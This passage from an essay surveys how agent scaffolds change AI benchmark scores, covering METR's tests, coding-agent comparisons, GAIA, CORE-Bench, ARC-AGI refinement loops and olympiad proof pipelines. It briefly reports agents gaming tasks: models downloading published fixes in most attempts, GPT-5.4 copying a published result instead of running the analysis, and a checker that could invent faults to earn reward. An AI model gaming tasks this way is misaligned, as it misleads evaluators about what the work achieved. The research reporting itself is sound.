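These failures suggest that the commercial scaffolds had no clear advantage partly because their developers expect a person to check the work and reply, whereas METR's agents had to finish alone. METR thought small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might have produced moderately better results. It also acknowledged that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for coding, might use Codex much better than GPT-5 did, though it doubted this would more than double the time horizon.

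An earlier METR evaluation gives some support to that doubt. The coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold, while METR estimated it at less than an hour with Codex. The two sets of tasks weren't identical, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but nothing suggests that the model performed much better with Codex.

### Similar scores at very different costs

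In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three open-source coding scaffolds: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 command-line tasks, with nearly identical instructions for each scaffold. Qwen 3.6 Plus always reasons before it answers.

| Scaffold | Qwen: tasks solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tasks solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
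|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

With the same model, the scores of any two scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 points. Even the 8-point difference had a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. Tokens per solved task, however, differed by a factor of about 40.

That factor may be too high. With Qwen, Goose's figures come to only about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A scaffold that resends the instructions and conversation at every turn would normally use far more than 750. Vats and Golev used the single total that Goose reported for each attempt, and they acknowledged that differences in how the scaffolds count tokens may explain some of the gap.

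The comparison between OpenHands and OpenCode is less doubtful, and their token use differed by less than a factor of two. But *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) also found large differences in cost. It tested seven scaffolds on one well-defined software task. The five widely used ones cost 5 to 28 times as much as the two small ones and failed more often.

Costs can differ this much because a model has no memory between calls, so the software has to keep sending it the earlier conversation. If the standing instructions take up $p$ tokens, each step adds $a$ tokens to the conversation, and the agent takes $n$ steps, then the total input is:

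$$np + \frac{a\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. On one set of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took an average of 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an assumption made only for illustration, the totals are about 7.1 million tokens for Claude Code and 10 million for mini-SWE-agent, because the extra steps add more tokens than the shorter instructions save.

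Those step counts come from the most careful of the recent comparisons, Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026). Liu and Han tested seven models, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, mainly on SWE-bench Verified. Unlike most earlier researchers, they also ran the same model in the same scaffold more than once to see how much scores varied between identical runs.

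This control matters because agents are erratic. On the 45 hardest tasks, running the same scaffold again typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks from success to failure or the reverse. Switching to another scaffold also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%. For four of the models, Liu and Han also ran a larger set of about 445 easier tasks:

| Scaffold | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
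|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 95.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5%, 70.3% | 79.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 93.4% |

Where a cell has two figures, they come from repeated runs. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and the margin of error ruled out an average difference of more than about 1 point either way. For single models, Liu and Han could usually rule out differences above 5 points between two scaffolds, but not smaller ones, which can matter near the top of the scale. With Opus 5.5, Claude Code led by 2 points, which would mean over a quarter fewer failures than mini-SWE-agent if the lead were real. But the lead wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and Claude Code had no lead on the hardest 45 tasks.

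The clearest exception was OpenCode, which lost 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. The model's responses sometimes exceeded the scaffold's length limit. Claude Code told it to continue where it had stopped, but OpenCode didn't. On the larger set of tasks, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended this way, and 33 of those failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. On the larger set, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart with that model, so even a repeated result on 45 tasks didn't carry over to other tasks of the same kind.

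The cost of a scaffold also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. It succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts, compared with 36 for OpenCode, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest.

Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on spreadsheet editing and data analysis. In spreadsheet editing, they ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds. In data analysis, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. These results extend the finding beyond software repair, though only for one model.

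### Starace's 28-point gap

The main evidence for large scaffold effects in current models comes from Starace's experiment on GAIA, the test of web research and file handling. The first scaffold was ReAct. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools, then carried it out in a new conversation. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault.

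| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier level, the gap shrank from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, as Starace had predicted. On the harder level it didn't, and Opus had the largest gap, scoring 84% in its best scaffold and 56% in ReAct. But GPT-5.5, also a leading model, had a gap of only 6 points. Scaffold sensitivity seems to have depended more on the model's developer and the difficulty of the task than on general ability.

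The experiment can't show how much scaffolds add to models that reason at length, because Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan or review its work may partly replace the reasoning the model would otherwise do. In that case, turning reasoning off would make such scaffolds look more helpful than they are in normal use.

Liu and Han found a hint of this when they turned off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning on the 45 hardest coding tasks. Its score in mini-SWE-agent fell by 11 points, while its scores in Claude Code and OpenCode rose by 2 and 3 points. With reasoning on, mini-SWE-agent had been the best of the three for this model, so a comparison without reasoning would have given a different ranking. But 11 points is only about five tasks, and Liu and Han estimate that a test of this size would detect a 13-point difference only about half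 the time.

Starace's scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model operated page by page, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor instead. Those two organised the work quite differently, but for Opus they improved on ReAct by almost the same estimated amount, so much of Opus's 28-point gap could have come from the tools.

Starace considers the comparison between the two scaffolds with identical tools the only clean test of how the work is organised. On the harder level, Gemini scored 86.0% with the plan-first scaffold and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater. On the easier level, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% and 84.3% respectively, while Haiku did much worse with the plan-first scaffold than with the other two. How the work is organised can therefore matter when tools are equal and reasoning is off, but those two scaffolds give much less support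 for a general effect as large as 28 points.

There is some evidence that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that *Harness-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing scaffolds on realistic work, found weaker models more sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Liu and Han's results on the larger set of coding tasks fit that pattern. The two Qwen models had the lowest scores, and those scores varied by up to 5 and 9 points between scaffolds, while the scores of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Opus 5.5 varied by about 2 points at most. But the 9-point difference came partly from a limit on response length, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

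### General and specialised scaffolds

A scaffold designed for one kind of task can include instructions and tools that a general one lacks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks. They built a general scaffold and compared it with a specialised one on two benchmarks, with 12 pairs of runs on each. Some pairs used the same model at different levels of reasoning.

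The specialised scaffold did better than the general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. It did better in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, the specialised scaffold would win at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time and at least 11 about 0.3% of the time, so the evidence for its advantage is stronger in software repair. The general scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

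The best scaffold also depended on the model. On a test of website use, Claude models did better in BrowserUse, which controls a browser automatically, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 for the whole test and Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577, although their scores were only two points apart.

A December 2025 result seemed to overturn the advantage of specialised scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the leaderboard's team, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the specialised scaffold, and 78% in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved, from 44% to 62%. But the older Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent, scoring 51% compared with 42% in Claude Code. The team suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code,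 or that detailed instructions written for weaker models were now hindering stronger ones.

Later results make both explanations less convincing. Nicholas Carlini, who had submitted the Claude Code scaffold, found that the benchmark had marked some correct answers wrong, and the team confirmed this. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected or replaced the faulty tasks and ran three models on the resulting 39 tasks. The third column gives results for Claude Code with the Claude models and Codex with GPT-5.4.

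| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% (reasoning off) | 89.7% (on) | 82.1% (on) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (off) | 92.3% (on) | 82.1% (off) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% (medium) | 94.9% (medium) | 84.6% (high) |

The gap between Opus 4.5's scores with CORE-Agent and Claude Code shrank from 36 points on the original benchmark to less than 8 on the revised one. Faults in the original benchmark may have caused much of the earlier gap, although the set of tasks also changed. Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent, so the scaffold's instructions did not hold back every strong model.

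GPT-5.4 is the best example of a large scaffold effect in a model that was reasoning. Its scores in CORE-Agent and Codex differed by 44 points at the same reasoning setting. Each scaffold was run only once on 39 tasks, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Nadgir and colleagues looked through the transcripts for the cause. In one task, the data links pointed to a folder that didn't exist. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment, while Opus 4.6 replaced the broken links and ran the analysis. GPT-5.4 also tried to read answers from images of charts in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% in Codex, where it nearly always took them from the program's output. Reading charts worked well when the original code had run properly, but only about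 half the time when the agent gave up on running it.

GPT-5.4 could evidently do most of these tasks, but its score in CORE-Agent didn't reflect that ability. This doesn't amount to a 44-point elicitation gap, because many people use GPT-5.4 in Codex by default and would have got worse results by switching to CORE-Agent. However, an evaluator who tested GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent would have badly underestimated it.

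### Why the comparisons disagree

Most of the large gaps involve at least one scaffold with a serious handicap. In Starace's experiment, ReAct had different tools. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 failed to recover from broken links that another model repaired. An incomplete connection to the benchmark can also handicap a scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. METR, like Liu and Han, compared only mature products or well-tested loops, all of which let the model run commands, edit files and see the results. Once a scaffold provides those basics, further features appear to add much less on coding tasks.

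Limits on memory, time or output can produce large differences even between scaffolds with the same tools. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran one model on 169 software tasks with a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of 20,480 tokens, which is very small for this kind of work. One version of the scaffold sent the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or got stuck. The model solved 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second, and three other models also did better with the second.

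Managing the conversation well matters less with a normal context window, but it still has some effect. In Liu and Han's experiment, mini-SWE-agent couldn't shorten conversations, and 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts on the hardest tasks ended because the window was full. The other two scaffolds failed on most of the same tasks, so the missing feature prevented few successes. METR's check with 32 million tokens suggests that a shortage of tokens didn't affect its own comparison.

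The kind of task probably matters too. In software repair, the agent can run tests and learn from errors in any scaffold with a command line. Web research lacks such a clear signal of success, and an agent may have to decide which pages to trust, read files in unfamiliar formats or notice that it has misunderstood the question. A planner or reviewer can help more there. Starace found that on GAIA's harder level, agents that met an error while using a tool still reached the right answer 57% of the time with the planner, actor and rater, compared with 38% in ReAct. Again, the different tools may explain some of the gap.

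Chance accounts for some of the published differences. In one of Liu and Han's runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference when that run is analyzed alone. In the other run, the two scores were within 0.2 points. Liu and Han also cite Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran unchanged agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found that the best and worst runs differed by 2 to 6 points. Many scaffold comparisons use a single run on fewer tasks. Comparing only the best and worst of several scaffolds increases the effect of chance, because random variation alone would produce a gap between them.

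The same problem affects an older argument for scaffolds, that different ones let a model solve different problems. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds on 300 software tasks, all using GPT-4o. Together they solved 184 tasks, while the best one alone solved 147, and all five solved only 52 of the same tasks. But five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more tasks between them than any one run, which is why pass@5 is higher than pass@1. Without those repeated runs, we can't tell how many of the extra 37 tasks were solved because the scaffolds differed.

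### SWE-bench before and after reasoning models

Comparisons within one generation of models can't show whether scaffolds have become less important. The best evidence on that comes from SWE-bench Verified, where researchers have tested both simple and elaborate scaffolds for several years.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from just before reasoning models became common, about 33% with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The simple scaffold gave the model a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The best public scaffolds typically offered more tools or more run-time computation. They often had separate prompts for finding the fault, writing tests and trying again, which their developers had designed with this benchmark in mind. Some of the 29-point difference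 therefore came from more computation and from tailoring the scaffold to the benchmark.

The researchers expected a large difference to persist, forecasting that by January 2026 the best model would score 54% in a simple scaffold and 87% in the best available one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, which is well above the 54% forecast. It also reports that developers' own optimised scaffolds beat the best open ones by 2 to 4 points for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. The reported difference for GPT-5 was about 7 points, but the model versions and settings differed.

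The benefit fell from 29 points to 3, but it shrank less when measured as the share of failures removed. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best scaffold removed about 44% of the simple scaffold's failures. If an optimised scaffold adds 2 to 4 points to Opus 4.5's score, it removes about 9% to 17% of the failures.

Better models can explain this shrinkage even if reasoning played no special role. An agent that finds the fault, writes a test and retries on its own no longer needs separate prompts for those steps, and developers could have used several kinds of training to teach it them. Scores on this benchmark may also exaggerate ability. When Liu and Han first gave agents access to the web, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' access.

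The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a similar change on SWE-bench. It compared the strongest model in a simple ReAct scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold from outside developers. The gap was largest in late 2024, when better scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Until the most recent tests, a new model in a simple scaffold had generally failed to match the previous generation's best agent. Those tests showed signs that the gap was narrowing. The Institute cautioned that this might be because the benchmark was running out of difficult tasks, or because developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the latest models.

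By 2026, some of the engineering in commercial coding scaffolds made no measurable difference. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without its file-editing tools, then without its command line, and then in a year-old version of Claude Code. On the 45 hardest tasks, each result differed from the normal version's by at most one task. This was a small test of one model, but it suggests that Opus 5 could work around losing a tool if it had another way to do the job.

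Training a model in a particular scaffold can instead make the model depend on it. Liu and Han cite Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models trained on transcripts from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while the models they started from varied far less. Training has then absorbed the scaffold's way of working, but users benefit only if they run the model in a similar scaffold. Opus 5.5 showed little sign of this dependence in Liu and Han's tests, where it did about as well in the other two scaffolds as in Anthropic's own.

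Improving a scaffold can still raise success rates outside ordinary software repair. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model on its internal cybersecurity tests, for which it had already been building scaffolds. It changed the prompts, the tools and the way the agent handled long tasks, which raised the success rate by nearly 10 percentage points over its previous best scaffold. The improved version also needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. The Institute didn't name the model, so the result can't show whether newer models gain less from such work.

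## Case histories: gains from search and checking, and their move into training

In most of the coding comparisons, the scaffold gave the model tools and managed its conversation. Another kind of scaffold has the model attempt a problem, look for mistakes in the attempt and revise it, often many times. Outsiders have got some of their largest gains from released reasoning models this way, and developers now train models to do parts of this process on their own.

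### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks leading school students to write complete proofs for six problems. Models did badly on the July 2025 problems at first. MathArena, which tests models on recent competitions, had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and choose the most promising one for human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

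Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got each of these models to solve five of the six problems. One model does all the work in their pipeline, without web search, code or other tools:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour above reaching an answer and asks for partial results if the model can't find a full proof.
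2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. A second prompt tells the model to act as an Olympiad grader. It checks the solution step by step and lists every error or gap, without fixing any of them.
4. In an optional step, the model reviews the list and removes unjustified complaints.
5. The model revises the solution using the list, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five checks, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

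If a run fails, another starts from the beginning.

Part of the gain came from extra run-time computation. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and it almost always used them all in step 1 without finishing the problem. Step 2 gave it up to 32,768 more. Huang and Yang don't report the total number of model calls. A successful run takes at least seven (one to write, one to improve and five to check), each round of revision adds at least two more, and several runs may fail first. The baseline also used a lot of computation, since it included 32 full solutions, but without a call count nobody can compare the two at equal computation.

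The Olympiad result has other weaknesses. Huang and Yang at first told Gemini to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. They later got solutions to both without these hints, using more compute. They published the proofs as evidence but describe no outside grading, whereas independent graders scored the baseline. The pipeline did not solve Problem 6 with any of the three models.

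A second competition, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, provides better evidence because it took place after Huang and Yang had released their code, and MathArena ran the pipeline on it independently. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% by itself, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 human competitors. With the pipeline it scored 94.5%, enough for third place. The pipeline recovered 87% of the marks the model had lost on its own.

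It isn't clear how soon a later model could do as well on the Olympiad problems without such a pipeline. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and ByteDance announced strong results on the same problems soon after the competition, using their own systems. But no later model appears to have a published score on these six problems from a single attempt at each.

### Why repeated checks help

A model that usually fails can still produce a reliable answer if it is better at spotting errors than at avoiding them. Suppose it proves a problem correctly on 5% of attempts. When it checks a proof, it passes a correct one 95% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. After a single check, only about 14% of the accepted proofs would be correct, because wrong proofs are so much more common. If a proof must pass five independent checks, the share becomes:

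$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95^5}{0.05 \times 0.95^5 + 0.95 \times 0.3^5} \approx 0.94$$

The model would need about 24 attempts, on average, to produce a proof that passed. Revision should reduce that number, since the model can repair a nearly correct proof instead of starting again.

The calculation holds only if the checks are independent. A model that misunderstood something when writing a proof may overlook the resulting flaw every time it checks. Huang and Yang observed that their checker seldom missed critical errors and usually caught those it had missed when run again, but they didn't measure how often it was wrong.

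### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs per puzzle

Ordinary software can do much of the checking on ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows three example pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A program that implements the right rule must reproduce all the examples.

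Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle and ran them on the examples. Greenblatt then showed GPT-4o the output of the 12 most promising programs and collected about 3,000 attempts to correct them. A vote among the programs that fitted every example determined the final answers.

This method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public puzzles, with three guesses at each. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then tested the method on puzzles it keeps off the internet. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, GPT-4o scored 5% alone and 43% with Greenblatt's method.

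Greenblatt also estimated how much each part contributed. Doubling the number of programs added about 3 percentage points. Several versions of the prompt together reached 37% without revision. To reach that score, the best version alone would have needed about 4,000 programs and the first version about 43,000, so better wording and clearer grid descriptions cut the computation needed by roughly a factor of ten. Revision then raised the score from 37% to 50%. Without revision, the best prompt would have needed about 100,000 programs to reach 50%. The largest of these numbers come from extrapolating a fitted line well beyond the data, but showing the model what its program had done was evidently much more useful than asking for the same number of new programs.

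At first, reasoning training reproduced only part of this gain. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o1-preview scored 18% on the same hidden puzzles with a plain prompt. That was about a third of the way from GPT-4o's score alone to its score with Greenblatt's method. o1-preview also took 14 times as long per puzzle as GPT-4o alone.

In December 2024, six months after Greenblatt's post, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% without an outsider's scaffold, passing Greenblatt's score. It cost an estimated $4,500 per puzzle, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted by Willison. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle.

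### Refinement loops on ARC-AGI-2

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the refinement loop the defining theme of that year's work. A refinement loop repeatedly improves a program for one puzzle using feedback on how well it works. Greenblatt's single round of correction was an early version, and it led to Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, which describes an evolutionary search that keeps the most successful candidates and generates variations on them.

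The best-known loop came from Poetiq, a start-up that trained no model of its own. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3* describes how the loop has an existing model generate a solution, criticise it, refine it and verify the result. ARC Prize (2025) confirmed that Poetiq had raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. The table lists this result alongside later ones, including one from Imbue, an AI company that used an evolutionary search.

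| System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC Prize's verified test | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | ARC Prize's verified test | 54% | $31 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | ARC Prize's verified test | 52.9% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC Prize's verified test | 54.2% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Public set | 88.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Imbue's search | Public set | 95.1% | $8.71 |

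Poetiq's loop cost 38 times as much as asking Gemini 3 Pro directly. The extra cost came to about $130 for each additional puzzle it solved.

Poetiq's lead was short. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) dates the preliminary result to 20 November 2025, and ARC Prize verified it in early December. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) announced the two GPT-5.2 scores on 11 December, so an unaided model had matched the loop three weeks after Poetiq's first announcement and six days after the verification. OpenAI could hardly have copied the method and trained a new model in that time. The two companies had reached similar scores independently, so a later model's matching score doesn't prove that its developer absorbed the earlier scaffold.

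Poetiq then put GPT-5.2 into its loop and scored 75% on the public puzzles, according to The Decoder, which calls this the first result above the average human test-taker's 60%. By late February 2026, less than three months after GPT-5.2's release, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 88.1% on the public puzzles without a loop (Imbue, 2026).

Imbue's own search still added 7 points to that score. Poetiq's loop added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had less room to improve. Imbue's search removed 59% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors, while Poetiq's loop removed a third of Gemini 3 Pro's. This counts against the idea that loops had stopped working on stronger models. It doesn't show that they had become more effective, because the searches and the sets of puzzles differed.

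The unaided scores may also have risen because developers trained on similar puzzles. ARC-AGI files represent each colour by a number. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had neither named the benchmark nor explained which number stood for which colour. It took this as strong evidence that the model's training data had included plenty of ARC material. A model that has practised a type of puzzle thousands of times may not need a loop to solve it, even if it was never taught to run loops in general.

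### ARC-AGI-3 and what the scaffold remembers

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its next benchmark, replaces the puzzles with short games. The model sees a coloured grid and makes one move at a time, without being told the rules or the goal. Each level is scored by squaring the ratio of a typical successful person's move count to the model's, so a model that takes ten times as many moves gets 1%. At least two people had completed every game on their first encounter with it, but in March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

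Before the release, the foundation had researchers build scaffolds around three of the games, then tried them on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one of these scaffolds, Opus 4.6's score on a version of the game TR87 rose from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. The foundation concluded that specially built scaffolds don't transfer to unfamiliar games. But TR87 isn't among the three games it names as the researchers' targets, so the scaffold seems to have transferred very well to some games and not at all to others.

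The foundation's official test gave models a minimal scaffold with no tools. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* traced many failures to the models' reasoning. For example, Opus 4.7 sometimes completed a first level without understanding why, then applied its mistaken idea to the next level.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found another cause. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. As the record grew, the scaffold also deleted the oldest entries. OpenAI changed both settings to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it, which it calls compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many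 output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

By early September 2026, ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on unpublished games. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
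| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra easily beat the score GPT-5.6 Sol had reached with the better settings about five weeks earlier, even though the games were harder. The newer model had therefore made up for the missing memory. But adding that memory still raised its score by 36 points at the maximum setting, compared with 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

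Oddly, GPT-6 Astra did twice as well on the standard scaffold with reasoning turned off as with a little reasoning. The scaffold kept the model's visible replies but not its private reasoning, so turning reasoning off may have helped by moving more of its thinking into the replies. ARC Prize doesn't report testing this explanation.

Unlike Poetiq's gains, these didn't require more computation. The full set of games cost $17,000 to $23,000 with the memory features and $26,000 to $50,000 without them. The gains are also a poor measure of the elicitation gap, since OpenAI already uses the same features in ChatGPT and Codex. As with GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent, the low scores came from an unsuitable scaffold.

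### Training a model to criticise its own proofs

Huang and Yang prompted a model to grade its own work, and Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one to do so in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Rewarding correct final answers doesn't work for proofs, because the reasoning itself has to be graded. Asking a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response didn't work well either. The model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws.

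Shao and colleagues began by training the checker. They prompted an earlier DeepSeek model to write proofs and refine them over several rounds, so an outside loop produced some of the training data. Mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fundamentally wrong. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the checker for giving grades close to the mathematicians' grades.

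This left a loophole, because a checker could give a bad proof the right grade while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the grade, and made the checker's reward depend on that judgment too. The second model's average quality rating of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the checker's grades were no less accurate.

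Finally, they trained a model to write a proof followed by its own assessment. If the response has the required format, the reward is:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

$R_{\text{proof}}$ is the checker's grade for the proof. $R_{\text{assessment}}$ is high when the model's own grade matches the checker's and the faults it reports are real. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model correctly identifies what is wrong with it, and 0 if the model calls it perfect. To get the most reward, the model has to find and fix its mistakes before it finishes.

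The training worked well enough for the model to guide its own revisions. Shao and colleagues gave it problems from the shortlist for the 2024 Olympiad, then repeatedly gave it back its own proof and assessment to revise. The proofs improved with more rounds, up to eight. The model still needed software to restart it, because it could often tell that a proof was faulty but reached the limit of 128,000 tokens per attempt before it could fix it.

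The hardest problems went through a much larger search, which started with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each. In every round, each of the 64 best proofs was paired with eight reports from its checks, and the model wrote a revised proof for each pair. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. If every revised proof also received 64 checks, a single problem could require more than 500,000 checks.

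With this search, the model solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems, as many as Huang and Yang's pipeline had solved with general-purpose models. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues had trained the model to check and revise, but it still needed the outside loop on the hardest problems. They give no Olympiad score without the search, so it's unclear how much of the success came from training.

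### Search and memory inside commercial products

Developers can also build the extra search into a product, so that users select a setting instead of writing a scaffold. Google's Gemini Deep Think, for example, explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. On one ARC puzzle, ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Users still pay for that computation. By Imbue's figures, Deep Think cost $13.62 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, more than the $8.71 that Imbue's own search cost on the public set.

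Memory has only partly moved into training. OpenAI says its models learn to solve long tasks in conversations that keep their earlier reasoning and replace old material with a summary when space runs out. Earlier scaffolds also summarised conversations, but for models that weren't specially trained to use the summaries. A model with that training may use summaries better, but it still depends on software to keep them. A model can score poorly without that software, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold.

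### Scaffold parts that come and go

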